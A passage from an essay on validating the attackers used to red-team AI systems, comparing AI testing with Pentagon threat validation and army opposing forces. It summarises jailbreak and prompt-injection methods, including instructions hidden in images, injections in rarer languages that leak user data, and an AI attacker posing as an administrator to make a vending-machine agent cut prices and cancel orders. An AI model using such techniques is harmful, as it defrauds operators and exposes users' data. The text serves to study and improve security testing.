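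Oathout and colleagues themselves advise copying attackers' usual setup, in which the model works as a coding agent that can run the programs it writes, and having cyber experts judge the results. Testing with the 1,849 prompts doesn't follow this advice. Scale would profit if developers took it, because coding-agent tests need more skilled labour than a prompt list does, but the advice fits what investigators have found on attackers' machines. A developer could screen each new version of a model with the prompts and run the agent tests only on versions that pass.

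### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some automated attacks calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter a model's output. A program can use them to improve an attack step by step, sometimes producing a string that looks like gibberish but gets the model to comply. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's internals, and for years much academic work on attacking AI assumed an adversary who had it.

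Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that actual attackers use much simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incidents involving gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's AI detector for phishing websites, which had been uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022. They examined 100 suspicious pages by hand and found old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

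The sample contained pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it may have missed attacks good enough to fool the detector completely. In their 2023 conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues gave a cautious answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Their economic argument has held up better. A real attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and must get past the whole system, including the parts that don't use AI. Facebook's spam defences, one of their case studies, had several layers, and few events reached the deep-learning model at the bottom. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning, published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured how much human effort was needed.

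Microsoft's experience supports the argument. By October 2024 its red team had tested more than 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text, but often complied when the testers put the same instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team manually wrote injections, some in less widely used languages, to discover a product's internal functions, then got the product to run them and leak a user's private data. A gradient attack on the model alone would have missed most of that route. These accounts don't come from a controlled comparison, but the team had both kinds of tool available.

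Gradients have become easier to get since 2022. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Beam can compute its gradients, and attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. Little has changed in other fields. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see inside them or query them freely.

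AI has also made it easier to search for attacks without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same search as a gradient method but tries random changes and keeps the best. A gradient-based test can stand in for this attacker and runs faster, as long as the owner estimates how many more tries the real attacker would need and whether the provider would notice them. An AI attacker can search more intelligently by reading the model's refusal and writing a better prompt. Most known attackers still fit the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", but an owner can no longer assume that real attackers work by hand.

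### Human and AI attackers compared

In several comparisons, automated attackers have usually outperformed human ones. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the security challenges tested. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that needed a creative idea. The figures come from users' sessions, so the advantage may partly reflect the skill of the people who knew how to automate.

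Human testers and automated methods also find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that human testers often miss the strange-looking inputs that gradient methods find. Automated methods had not come up with some tricks that people invented, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. These tricks transferred well between models. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 75% of the time with a library of human-devised attacks, 78% with attacks it had proposed itself, and more often with both, though the paper gives the combined rate as 82% in one place and 86% in another.

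GPT-Red is a much stronger AI attacker. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of AI defenders that were learning alongside it, with about as much computing power as the company uses for the equivalent stage of training a production model. Wallace and colleagues took the scenarios from the 2025 competition and replaced the human contestants' attacks with new ones that AI models wrote against GPT-5.1. With one attempt and no chance to practise, the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could try attacks on the defender and revise them, and GPT-Red did best under those same conditions.

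GPT-5.5 improved greatly without any change to the model itself, so some of the advantage came from equipment. Nasr and colleagues also point out that an automated attacker may make many times more attempts than a person, so comparing success per attempt is unfair to the program, while comparing total successes can be unfair to the person. Comparing the cost of each usable attack, including wages and computing, would be more useful to an owner, but these studies seldom do so.

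GPT-Red's working conditions only partly resemble a real attacker's. It can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, a tighter limit than some real attackers would face. But it usually sees the user's latest message, and sometimes the defender's full response and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, none of which would be available to a criminal who plants a malicious web page. The tests also leave out protections outside the model, which OpenAI acknowledges inflates the success rate. The researchers also acknowledge that humans may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

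GPT-Red has also beaten a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by pretending to be a trusted administrator, a lie that a human scammer might also have tried early on.

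Professional red teamers have been slower to adopt automation than these results might suggest. Eleven of the 15 interviewed for *Organization Matters* had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. The study dates from 2025, before GPT-Red, so opinions may have changed. The comparisons are another reason to pair people with AI agents, as recent attackers do. People can invent the approaches and have the models produce variations.

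### What testers get paid for

Bounty hunters can be as skilled as criminals and often start with the same access. They differ mainly in how they are paid. A tester paid per finding wants violations that are new or quick to produce, while an attacker wants a usable result with the least effort and doesn't care how old the method is.

A bounty that pays the same amount for every violation can steer testers away from the attacks criminals would choose. Suppose it pays $500 for each new violation, and a tester needs one hour to coax a few lines of forbidden text out of a model but 20 hours to build a complete, working phishing kit. The tester earns $500 an hour from the text and $25 an hour from the kit. A criminal earns nothing from the text, but $150 an hour from the kit if it brings in $3,000. With these invented figures, the developer would receive plenty of forbidden text and hardly any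 phishing kits, and might conclude that kits are difficult to build.

Bounties also tend to reward only the first person to report a flaw. If the developer hasn't fixed it, other hunters have no reason to report it too, even though criminals may be using it every day. A hunter who finds a valuable flaw might also get a better price from criminals. The reports that reach the developer could therefore be missing the best attacks.

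Contest rules shape behaviour in the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of the subject. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, but it ranked lower because the scoring did not account for the time teams took.

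Hourly pay removes the incentive to pile up trivial findings, but it also rewards people for doing very little. A better contract might keep the hourly pay but add a bonus for a finished result that an independent expert judges usable, and a further bonus for reaching the same result more cheaply. It should also pay testers to confirm that an old attack still works. The shop could pay its testers an hourly wage plus a share of the play money they extract, minus what they spent. They would then have much the same reasons as the scammers to repeat a dull lie that works.

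### Time, tools and access

The attacker's profile should determine what the testers get. The shop's pair need only their evenings and what $500 a month buys, including AI tools. A team playing an OC3 criminal group needs months, experienced people and much better equipment.

It is easy to give testers too little access to the target or too much. If the product is on public sale, attackers can practise on it, so testers should be able to as well. GPT-5.5 improved when it could query the defender, which suggests how much a test can miss when it allows only one blind attempt. But testers should see internal probabilities or another user's messages only when the real attacker would.

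The choice of safeguards also depends on what the developer wants to learn. Developers can turn the filters off, as Hong and colleagues did, to see what a model could do for an attacker who got past all of them, but they have to leave the filters on to learn how the product would fare. Safeguards may also obstruct people less than expected. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards.

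Testers should use the same interface as attackers, such as a chat window, a coding agent or a voice call. To see how a scammer might use a language model, Bullwinkel and colleagues connected one to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so it could talk with a victim. Reading the model's answers on a screen would not have shown how convincing they sounded on the phone. Tools should also suit the target. For example, Microsoft's team doesn't test a small model with instructions encoded in base64 if the model can't decode them.

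Human testers also need practice with the tools. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use, but their use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda break-in used about a thousand times as many tokens. Agents reread the same text many times, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in useful work. Even so, a tester typing questions into a chatbot poorly represents an attacker who leaves a group of agents running overnight.

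### A cooperative test before an adversarial one

To cope with limited time, Pentagon testers run two kinds of test. DOT&E's 2014 procedures begin with a cooperative assessment, in which testers work openly with the system's staff and aim to find all the significant vulnerabilities and judge the risk that an attacker would exploit them. The testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview people, run automated scans and test passwords. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team attacks the system as an enemy would.

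The cooperative work can also replace reconnaissance when the red team has no time to do its own. A foreign intelligence service may study a weapon for years, while a red team, often short of staff, may get a few weeks. Like the leg-ups in bank tests, this help compensates for the shorter time but does not test whether the defenders would get early warning of an attack.

AI testers should do both cooperative and adversarial testing when attackers could reach valuable data or tools through the system and the owner depends on people or software to notice them. A coding agent with access to a company's network is a good candidate. In the cooperative phase, testers would see the agent's hidden instructions, permissions, filters and logs. The owner could then fix the obvious problems before paying for an adversarial team, which would start with only the access that a real attacker would have.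 Testers from the first phase can't forget what they have read, so the owner should either use a new team for the second or record which inside knowledge helped.

One phase is sometimes enough. A cooperative test suits an early prototype, when the developer mostly wants a list of flaws and there is no monitoring to test. It also covers much of what matters when anyone can download the model, because real attackers can examine it as closely as the testers can. An owner who only wants to know how often casual users succeed can run only the adversarial test.

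Suppose testers who can read the shop agent's instructions and refund rules find 12 ways to get an improper refund, and the shop leaves them all unfixed. Four pairs of testers then play the scammers, using only the chat, and together find three of the 12. The shop has an estimate of what its scammers would find in a week and a list of nine more routes that a better attacker or a former employee could use. If it had run only the cooperative test, it wouldn't know which three to fix first.

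## How the military validates a stand-in threat, and how to do it for AI

The shop's testers found three ways to get an improper refund, but real scammers might have found only one, or all 12. To learn whether the testers were good stand-ins, someone has to compare them with real scammers. The US military has a formal procedure for comparing the stand-ins it uses in tests with the real missiles, jammers and other weapons they imitate.

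The procedure separates validation from accreditation. Validation determines how accurately a stand-in represents the real thing for a particular use, and accreditation is the official decision that the stand-in is acceptable for that use. Both definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), where "model" includes physical imitations as well as software.

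### From a threat report to an approved stand-in

The military starts with an intelligence report on the threats that one weapon system is likely to face. The Pentagon now calls this a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), a manual on test strategies, requires planners to refer to this report or an equivalent and to justify the threats they choose. "Validated" means that an intelligence authority has approved the description of the enemy. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Support to Capability Development* (2007) assigned that approval to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for the biggest programmes and to an Army office or command for the others.

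Planners then select the threats and threat attributes that could most affect the system. The worked examples in DOT&E's *Threat Representation* show that this selection depends heavily on the system being tested. The list for a helicopter called Dakota includes shoulder-fired missiles, GPS jammers and rifles. The list for the F-35 fighter includes enemy aircraft, guided missiles and jammers, but no rifles. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) tells testers to represent both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. This avoids some of the argument about which to prefer.

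The armed service developing the system compares the stand-in's attributes with those of the real threat. Suppose a real missile's seeker (the part that finds the target) ignores seven out of ten decoy flares. If the stand-in's seeker ignores only four, a helicopter's flares will work better in the test than they would in a war.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity*, which covers the 2021 financial year, describes a validation report that notes the differences between the stand-in and the intelligence and explains how they might affect the adequacy of the test. For the missile, the report would say that the test exaggerates how much protection flares give. The U.S. Army regulation likewise treats every difference that affects a test issue as a potential limitation of the test.

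The government agency that runs the test then decides whether to accredit the stand-in. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation* gives the example of a "Big Weapon Model" that testers may use to estimate how far a weapon misses its target in one named test. The accreditation also states that the model leaves out enemy countermeasures. Using the model for anything else requires a new accreditation, though the earlier work may make that easier.

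Finally, the testers declare what the stand-in can't show. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires each test plan to state its limitations and how they are expected to affect the evaluation.

DOT&E and the DIA jointly run an office that helps with much of this, the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA). The responsibilities have changed little between the older guidance and the 2024 rules:

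| Task | Older guidance | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | System Threat Assessment Report | Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report |
| Have the final say on models of foreign forces | DIA | DIA |
| Check the validation report | DOT&E approves it, through TETRA | DOT&E reviews it for programmes under its oversight |
| Accredit the stand-in | The test agency | The test agency, or a separate live-fire organisation for live-fire tests |
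| Approve its use in a test | DOT&E, through the test plan | DOT&E, through the test plan, for programmes under its oversight |

The 2024 rules changed the standard of proof more than the division of labour. They replaced two memoranda, from 2016 and 2017, that DOT&E's older guidance on simulations had relied on.

### When the real weapon isn't available

DOT&E's *Threat Representation* guidance for testing satellites and other space systems tells test agencies to use the actual threat whenever possible. If nobody has it, the armed service should try to buy or build it before the test. Testers may use an accredited surrogate if the actual threat is impractical, against policy or unacceptably dangerous. If they can't get a realistic surrogate, they may use an accredited simulation.

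The last resort is a white card, an event that the people running the test declare to have happened. For example, they might give a red team an administrator's password and tell everyone to proceed as if the team had stolen it. The card saves time, but it provides no evidence that an attacker could have stolen the password. The Department of Defense therefore requires testers to report every white card in a cyber test and its effect on the results. Testers must also record whether the defenders responded to a card or to something they had detected, since otherwise a reader might credit them with detecting an attack they were told about.

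DOT&E wrote the space guidance partly because planners had long assumed that satellites would operate undisturbed. Under the guidance, planners can't leave a threat out of a test merely because nobody designed the system to withstand it. Likewise, if people with 40 stolen accounts use a chatbot, its developer should include them in the test even if the chatbot was never meant to resist them.

AI testers can sometimes take the first option in the order and use the attackers' actual tool. A company worried about automated break-ins could run ARTEX, the toolkit that Vapor Panda used, on an isolated copy of its network. But the threat also includes the person directing the tool, and in the test that person is a surrogate. By next spring, a copy of ARTEX from October may also represent attackers less well than a good imitation of the tools they are using then.

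### Live data, uncertainty and extrapolation

*Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), which the Department of Defense numbers Manual 5000.102, sets its standard for any model or simulation that testers use in place of live data from tests, experiments, training or combat. The test agency must set its acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, so that it can't loosen them after seeing how the simulation performed. The testers predict a live result, run the live test, compare the two and improve the simulation.

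The live conditions have to match the simulated ones, and there must be enough trials. Testers usually work out how many they need with a power analysis, which finds the smallest sample that would reliably reveal a difference of a given size. They are also not allowed to validate a simulation with the data they used to create, fit or train it. AI testers could easily break that rule. A language model given 40 scam conversations can produce another convincing one, but that doesn't show it would respond as a scammer does when the shop's agent says something new.

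Validation reports must estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as trials accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from an unknown but constant error, and more trials don't reduce it. Suppose real scammers succeed in 3% of attempts, but an AI stand-in succeeds in only 2% because it is a worse liar. After 115 attempts, the standard error of the stand-in's measured rate is

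√(0.02 × 0.98 / 115) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. After 11,500 attempts, it is 0.13 points. The result will still be about one point too low, however long the test runs. Automated attackers make this mistake tempting, because they can measure the wrong attacker very precisely.

Extrapolation means using a simulation under conditions for which nobody has live data. The Department of Defense wants testers to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can ask experts, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or vary its assumptions to see how much the results change. They can also validate it in parts. In some cases, they may use physical laws to extend live results, provided they quantify the uncertainty. Any result without live data behind it must come with a statement of its limitations, and sometimes the lack of data prevents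 accreditation altogether.

DOT&E also warns against averaging validation results across conditions. An AI scammer's success rate might be two percentage points too high for claims about missing parcels and two points too low for claims about damaged goods. The average error would be zero even though both rates were wrong.

### TETRA's work in 2025

The workload of DOT&E's Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) gives an idea of how much work this takes. In the 2025 financial year, TETRA provided intelligence, expertise and oversight for 14 validation efforts, including some for the F-35, the B-21 bomber and missile defence. It also managed 130 intelligence analysis projects and delivered 20 models of radio and infrared threats and more than 50 detailed models of electronic warfare threats. Its database describes over 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces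 of foreign equipment.

TETRA supported more than 17 validation efforts in 2021. The drop to 14 doesn't mean much, because one effort can be far bigger than another. The public figures also don't show how closely the stand-ins matched the threats, or whether anyone refused to accredit one.

TETRA still tries to get real foreign equipment. It keeps a list of the 50 pieces that testers most want, and in 2025 it delivered two new kinds of low-cost target to US test ranges. When it can't get a weapon, its analysts provide intelligence for building a surrogate. One current project is a model of an anti-satellite threat that the Pentagon can't fully test live for safety, security and policy reasons.

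TETRA is also developing models of enemy "cognitive" electronic warfare systems, which use AI to interpret signals and change their own behaviour in response. In 2025 it examined 38 projects on AI in electronic warfare, wrote 19 reports, and collected the results in a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. It was still setting up a board to coordinate work on AI threats. DOT&E had identified the need for models of foreign cognitive systems in 2021, and four years later the military was still working out how to represent them.

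In another project, the Army wanted to test a self-driving transport vehicle, and Pentagon specialists found that they could imitate an enemy using lasers to degrade the vehicle's vision sensors. The usual method works well for this test of an AI-dependent system because testers can measure a laser's power and beam.

### A validation table for an AI scammer

Suppose the shop wants to replace its human testers with an AI model that plays the refund scammers every night. Its fraud staff have records of 60 conversations with real scammers. They show the AI 40 of these as examples and hold back the other 20 for the comparison.

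The shop first states the intended use, which is to estimate whether two scammers with $500 a month could break even by typing claims to version 4 of its agent between January and March 2027. All the figures below are invented.

| Attribute | Real value and source | Stand-in's value | Difference | Direction of error | Verdict for this use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a week | 60 to 150, from fraud records | 115 | Within the range | Little either way | Accept |
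| Access | Customer chat through new accounts, from fraud records | The same | None | None | Accept |
| Feedback | The agent's replies, from the design of the chat | The replies and the shop's internal fraud score | Too much information | Agent looks too weak | Reject until the shop hides the score |
| Size of claim | $200 on average, from refunds later found to be fraudulent | $310 on average | $110 too high | Unclear, since big claims earn more but may prompt more checks | Reject until the shop limits the claims |
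| Persistence | About three more messages after a refusal, from the held-back conversations | Nine | Six too many | Agent looks too weak | Accept with a limit of three |
| Type of story | Missing parcels in 12 of the 20 held-back conversations, photographs of damaged goods in five, other stories in three | Missing parcels in 95 of 100 trial conversations, and no photographs | Too little variety | Agent looks too safe | Accept for missing parcels only |
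| Fear of exposure | Scammers avoid using their own names, a guess by fraud staff | None | Too bold | Agent looks too weak | Accept, but declare it |
| Ingenuity | Unknown | Found two of the 12 known routes in four trial weeks, while the human testers found three | Nobody can calculate it | Probably makes the agent look too safe | Not validated |

The shop can fix several of these differences in an afternoon. It would probably have missed some of them without the table, because an AI attacker's success rate looks normal even when the attacker can see the fraud score.

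After making the fixes, the shop compares the whole stand-in with real scammers. DOT&E's older guidance treats this as more important than checking every part, since parts that match separately may not behave realistically together. Real scammers made 300 missing-parcel claims to version 3 of the agent, and the shop later discovered that nine of them (3%) had worked. The stand-in makes 690 such claims to the same version, and 12 (1.7%) work. The gap is 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 3.4, so the stand-in could be about as good as the scammers or much worse.

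According to a power analysis, the shop would need about 1,500 claims each from the stand-in and the scammers to have an 80% chance of detecting that the stand-in succeeds half as often (1.5% against 3%). The shop can easily run the AI again, but it has only 300 real claims and presumably doesn't want to attract more. Even 1,500 may be too few, because the calculation assumes independent attempts, and a good liar's attempts tend to succeed together.

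The 3% may also be too low. If the shop missed as many successful scams as it found, the real figure is 18 out of 309, or 5.8%.

This is still enough evidence for the shop to accredit the AI to show that scammers can profit from missing-parcel claims, but not to show that they can't. The scammers break even at one success in 200, or 0.5%. If the AI succeeds 1.7% of the time against version 4, the shop can reasonably conclude that real scammers could make money, because the AI seems to be the weaker attacker. If the AI succeeds only 0.3% of the time, the shop can't conclude that it is safe, because scaling 0.3% up by the ratio of 3% to 1.7% gives about 0.5%, the break-even rate.

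The shop would need to make a separate accreditation decision if it wanted the AI only to check whether each new version of the agent is easier to fool than the last. A constant error matters less in that comparison because it affects both versions. But if a new version gets better at spotting AI-written text, the stand-in's success rate will fall while human scammers do as well as before. The shop would have to check for that before accrediting the AI for this use.

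The record should also show who made the comparison, when, and with which version of the stand-in. The Department of Defense requires these details, along with the dates of the data. They matter at least as much for AI, because a provider may update the model behind a stand-in without the tester changing anything, and the earlier validation would then no longer describe the stand-in being used.

### Intent and ingenuity

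A missile is much easier to validate than a person, which is a fair objection to applying the military's method to AI. Engineers can put a seeker on a bench, show it a flare and measure what it does. They can also use physics to predict how it will behave at distances they haven't tested. No comparable law predicts what lie a scammer will invent after the old ones stop working.

The military has the same difficulty with human attackers. The Department of Defense requires an official red team for tests in contested cyberspace, and the National Security Agency must certify the team if it works on Pentagon networks. The test plan has to describe the threats the team will portray and, where applicable, their validation. Certification may be good evidence that a team is competent, but a competent team can still think differently from the enemy. DOT&E has reported a gap between Pentagon red teams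 and the states they portray, which is a reason not to assume that a competent team represents the enemy well.

The shop can't observe scammers' greed, but it can partly measure their intent by how much they claim, how often they return and when they give up. Where it doesn't know a value, it can test several. If the AI succeeds 1.6% of the time with three messages after a refusal and 1.9% with nine, the exact persistence of real scammers hardly matters for the break-even question. If the rate instead jumps from 0.3% to 2%, the shop would next need to find out how persistent real scammers are.

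Ingenuity can't be validated this way. A tester can give an attacker more time, tools or feedback, but can't directly adjust how inventive the attacker is. The table should therefore list ingenuity as "not validated", which is one more reason to use several unlike stand-ins. The Department of Defense also tells planners to give cyber testers freedom to explore, within legal and safety limits. This freedom won't ensure that a team is as imaginative as the enemy, but a strict script would prevent it from being so.

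### Thin evidence

The comparison can only be as good as the data on the real threat. Intelligence agencies can sometimes get that data by taking apart a captured weapon, but AI developers mostly have records of people who got caught, and for the most serious harms they may have almost no cases. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot could help a lone attacker build a biological weapon doesn't have 20 conversations from successful attackers to hold back for the comparison.

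When military planners lack details about a specific threat, the Department of Defense tells them to consider families of threats instead. An AI developer could similarly describe a group of novices with some scientific training, giving ranges for their money, time and skill, rather than describing one typical person. Manual 5000.102 allows rough estimates of uncertainty when better ones are impossible, and a rough estimate that is written down is easier to correct than an unnoticed assumption.

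For rare, disastrous attacks, the developer can also make all the known differences between the stand-in and a real attacker favour the stand-in. It might get more money than a novice would plausibly have, a fully equipped laboratory and a model without safeguards. If it still fails, that is more reassuring than the failure of a stand-in with an unknown mixture of advantages and handicaps. The failure doesn't prove safety, since a real attacker could still have more patience or a better idea, but readers can at least see that most of the errors overstate the threat.

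If a developer has no data on real attacks, it shouldn't accredit a stand-in to estimate how often such attacks would succeed, but it can still use the stand-in to find flaws. The table remains useful because its blank cells show which claims lack evidence. Many published attack success rates would look less convincing in such a table because every real value would be missing.

### Developers who approve their own tests

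AI companies often build the stand-in, choose its conditions, run the test and decide what the result means. OpenAI did all of this with GPT-Red. Its researchers disclosed several differences between GPT-Red's working conditions and a real attacker's, which is much of what a validation report should contain. But nobody outside the company had to agree that the differences were acceptable.

The Pentagon divides these decisions among the DIA, DOT&E and a government test agency. DOT&E also analyses the test data itself and, for the programmes it oversees, reports independently to the congressional defence committees. The Pentagon lets the manufacturer's employees take part in an operational test only to the extent that they would help operate or support the system in real missions.

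This separation is less complete than it looks, because all of these offices belong to the department that is buying the weapon. TETRA also helps to develop threat models and oversees their validation, which gives it some reason to judge them favourably. Still, a programme manager who wants to use a weak imitation of the enemy needs approval from people who do not report to them.

An AI developer can copy part of the arrangement without a new regulator. It can separate the people who describe the attacker from those who build the attacks, as bank tests do, so that the first group can fill in the values for the real attacker before seeing what the stand-in can do. Someone outside both groups could then decide whether to accept the stand-in, using criteria the company set at the start.

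For the shop, a fraud analyst and a manager from another department would probably be enough, because the worst likely outcome is some money lost on refunds. A company deciding whether to release a model that might help with mass harm needs an outsider who can say no. If it doesn't have one, it should still publish the comparison but leave out the word "accredited", because other people can check a list of differences no matter who wrote it, but have no particular reason to accept the company's judgment that the differences don't matter.

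## Letting the attacker adapt during the test

The shop's AI scammer may try as often and claim as much as real scammers do, but it still represents them poorly if it has to keep telling the same lies after the agent has learned to refuse them, because a real scammer would change the story. Armies have the same problem in training when the enemy follows a fixed timetable, since soldiers may learn only to anticipate its next scheduled move.

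### How the US Army builds an enemy

Army Regulation 350-2 sets the rules for the Army's opposing forces (OPFORs). According to the US Army's *TTC Student Handbook* (2020), its aim is for soldiers to train against a "non-cooperative, free-thinking" enemy whose tactics, doctrine and equipment represent a composite of forces they might meet. The regulation puts the intelligence staff of the Army's training command, TRADOC G-2, in charge of the programme. TRADOC G-2's *OEE Red Diamond MAY16* (2016) explains that the staff study regular armies, irregular forces, criminal organisations and terrorism, then use the results to write the TC 7-100 series of manuals. One of these, the US Army's *TC 7-100.2 Opposing Force Tactics*, describes how the composite enemy fights.

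Exercise planners choose this enemy's home country from the Decisive Action Training Environment, an unclassified collection of invented countries in four regions of the world. One of them, Olvana, has military capabilities and tactics similar to China's, according to the US Army's *Jungle and arctic training highlighted at AUSA Global Force Symposium* (2024).

Permanent opposing force (OPFOR) units play the enemy at training centres in California, Louisiana and Germany. The US Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2018) requires each centre to provide a freethinking OPFOR "with an equal chance to win", and to let the consequences of commanders' decisions play out. The German centre can host ten visiting units a year, so its OPFOR gets far more practice on that ground than any visitor. This practice makes it a demanding opponent, but a real enemy might not know the ground so well.

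### A composite enemy or a copy of one country

The Army has changed its mind about how closely the OPFOR should resemble a particular country. The foreword to the US Army's *Opposing Force Operations* (2004) argued that nobody could predict the exact nature of the next conflict, so training needed a different type of OPFOR than in the past. Twenty years later, the head of intelligence at the training command told a conference that the Army had been moving from an OPFOR built around capabilities to one based on actual threats. According to the US Army's account of the conference, he recalled that the Army's chief of staff wanted soldiers to know the Chinese army as well as their predecessors had known the Soviets.

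A copy of one country's army prepares soldiers badly if the intelligence is wrong or the war is against someone else. A composite avoids that risk, but it may combine strengths that no real enemy has, and a real opponent's habits could surprise soldiers who have trained only against it. Olvana is a compromise. It is close enough to China to teach those habits, but planners can still change what they need to. The choice depends mostly on how sure the owner is about who will attack. An AI company that has already caught a particular group in its systems should copy that group. A company about to release a model to millions of strangers has more use for a composite, as the Army did when testing general proficiency.

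Neither approach lets the Army reproduce everything. "We cannot build everything," Mario Hoffmann, who directs the OPFOR programme, said at the 2024 symposium, adding that the Army tries to choose the most capable and most likely threats soldiers may see in the Pacific. At the conference, two working groups compared the OPFOR with recent fighting in Ukraine and Israel and produced ten recommendations in order of priority. They discussed gaps including drones, electronic warfare and anti-tank missiles carried by soldiers on foot. One analyst pointed out that racing drones flying at over 80 miles an hour change how a unit has to defend itself.

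That suggests that in AI tests too, a feature of the attacker is worth reproducing if it would change what the defender has to do. The shop's testers need to be able to come back with a new account, because the shop would then have to recognise them. They don't need to copy the scammers' spelling unless the agent reacts to it.

### Scripts and free play

In a scripted exercise, controllers decide in advance what the enemy will do and when. Every unit faces the same events, so controllers can compare units and make sure each one practises every task. In free play, the opposing side chooses its own moves and may win. Free play can expose weaknesses that the planners didn't think of, but two units may face different battles, which makes their results hard to compare.

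The Army's regulation contains some of both, giving the OPFOR an equal chance to win but allowing its capabilities to be adjusted to suit the training objectives. These rules are compatible if controllers set the OPFOR's strength beforehand and then do not interfere with its decisions. The shop could similarly send the same 50 claims to every version of its agent, for comparison, and separately let testers say whatever they like within the scammers' budget.

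Free play can be awkward for whoever is paying for the exercise, because if the enemy wins on the first day, the unit may never practise what it was supposed to do on the tenth. The US military faced this problem in front of reporters in 2002.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

On Congress's orders, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as an experiment to assess whether a joint headquarters could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations", a new concept of war. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, in a mix of live manoeuvres and computer simulation. In the scenario, set in 2007, the American side, Blue, had to deal with a rogue commander in a Gulf country who was threatening the region.

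Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the rogue commander who led Red, the opposing side. His *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) is the fullest account of Red's side. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, 11 years after a researcher asked for it.

Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic communications, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and directed aircraft with flashing lights from control towers. Red's commanders worked from broad orders and needed few further instructions. Van Riper's strategy was to obscure who was in charge on Red's side, keep Blue's forces out of the region, and use weapons and methods that Blue would find hard to match, including chemical weapons and terrorist groups.

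Controllers had limited this strategy before play began. They let Blue's ships and advance units arrive in the Gulf unhindered, and refused Red permission to lay mines or fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. They also barred Red from starting significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning, because Blue didn't have enough staff for round-the-clock play.

Blue then issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. On the 26th, Red rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. Early on the 27th, a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he struck first with a combined attack by aircraft, surface forces and missiles.

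A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. He then removed all the hits from missiles launched from aircraft, because the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting them down, but this saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam. The controllers nevertheless ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

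Two days later, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and giving orders to Red's chief of staff. Controllers told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons, saying it didn't fit the character he was playing, although he said his profile clearly allowed it. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, controllers had the Red troops on two of them surrender. Blue also failed to find the rogue commander, so the script supplied his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

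<br>

Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise. He objected to Blue no longer facing an enemy who could think and win, rather than to Blue getting its ships back. In his view, Blue's later victories were therefore weak evidence about whether the new concepts worked.

### The organisers' defence

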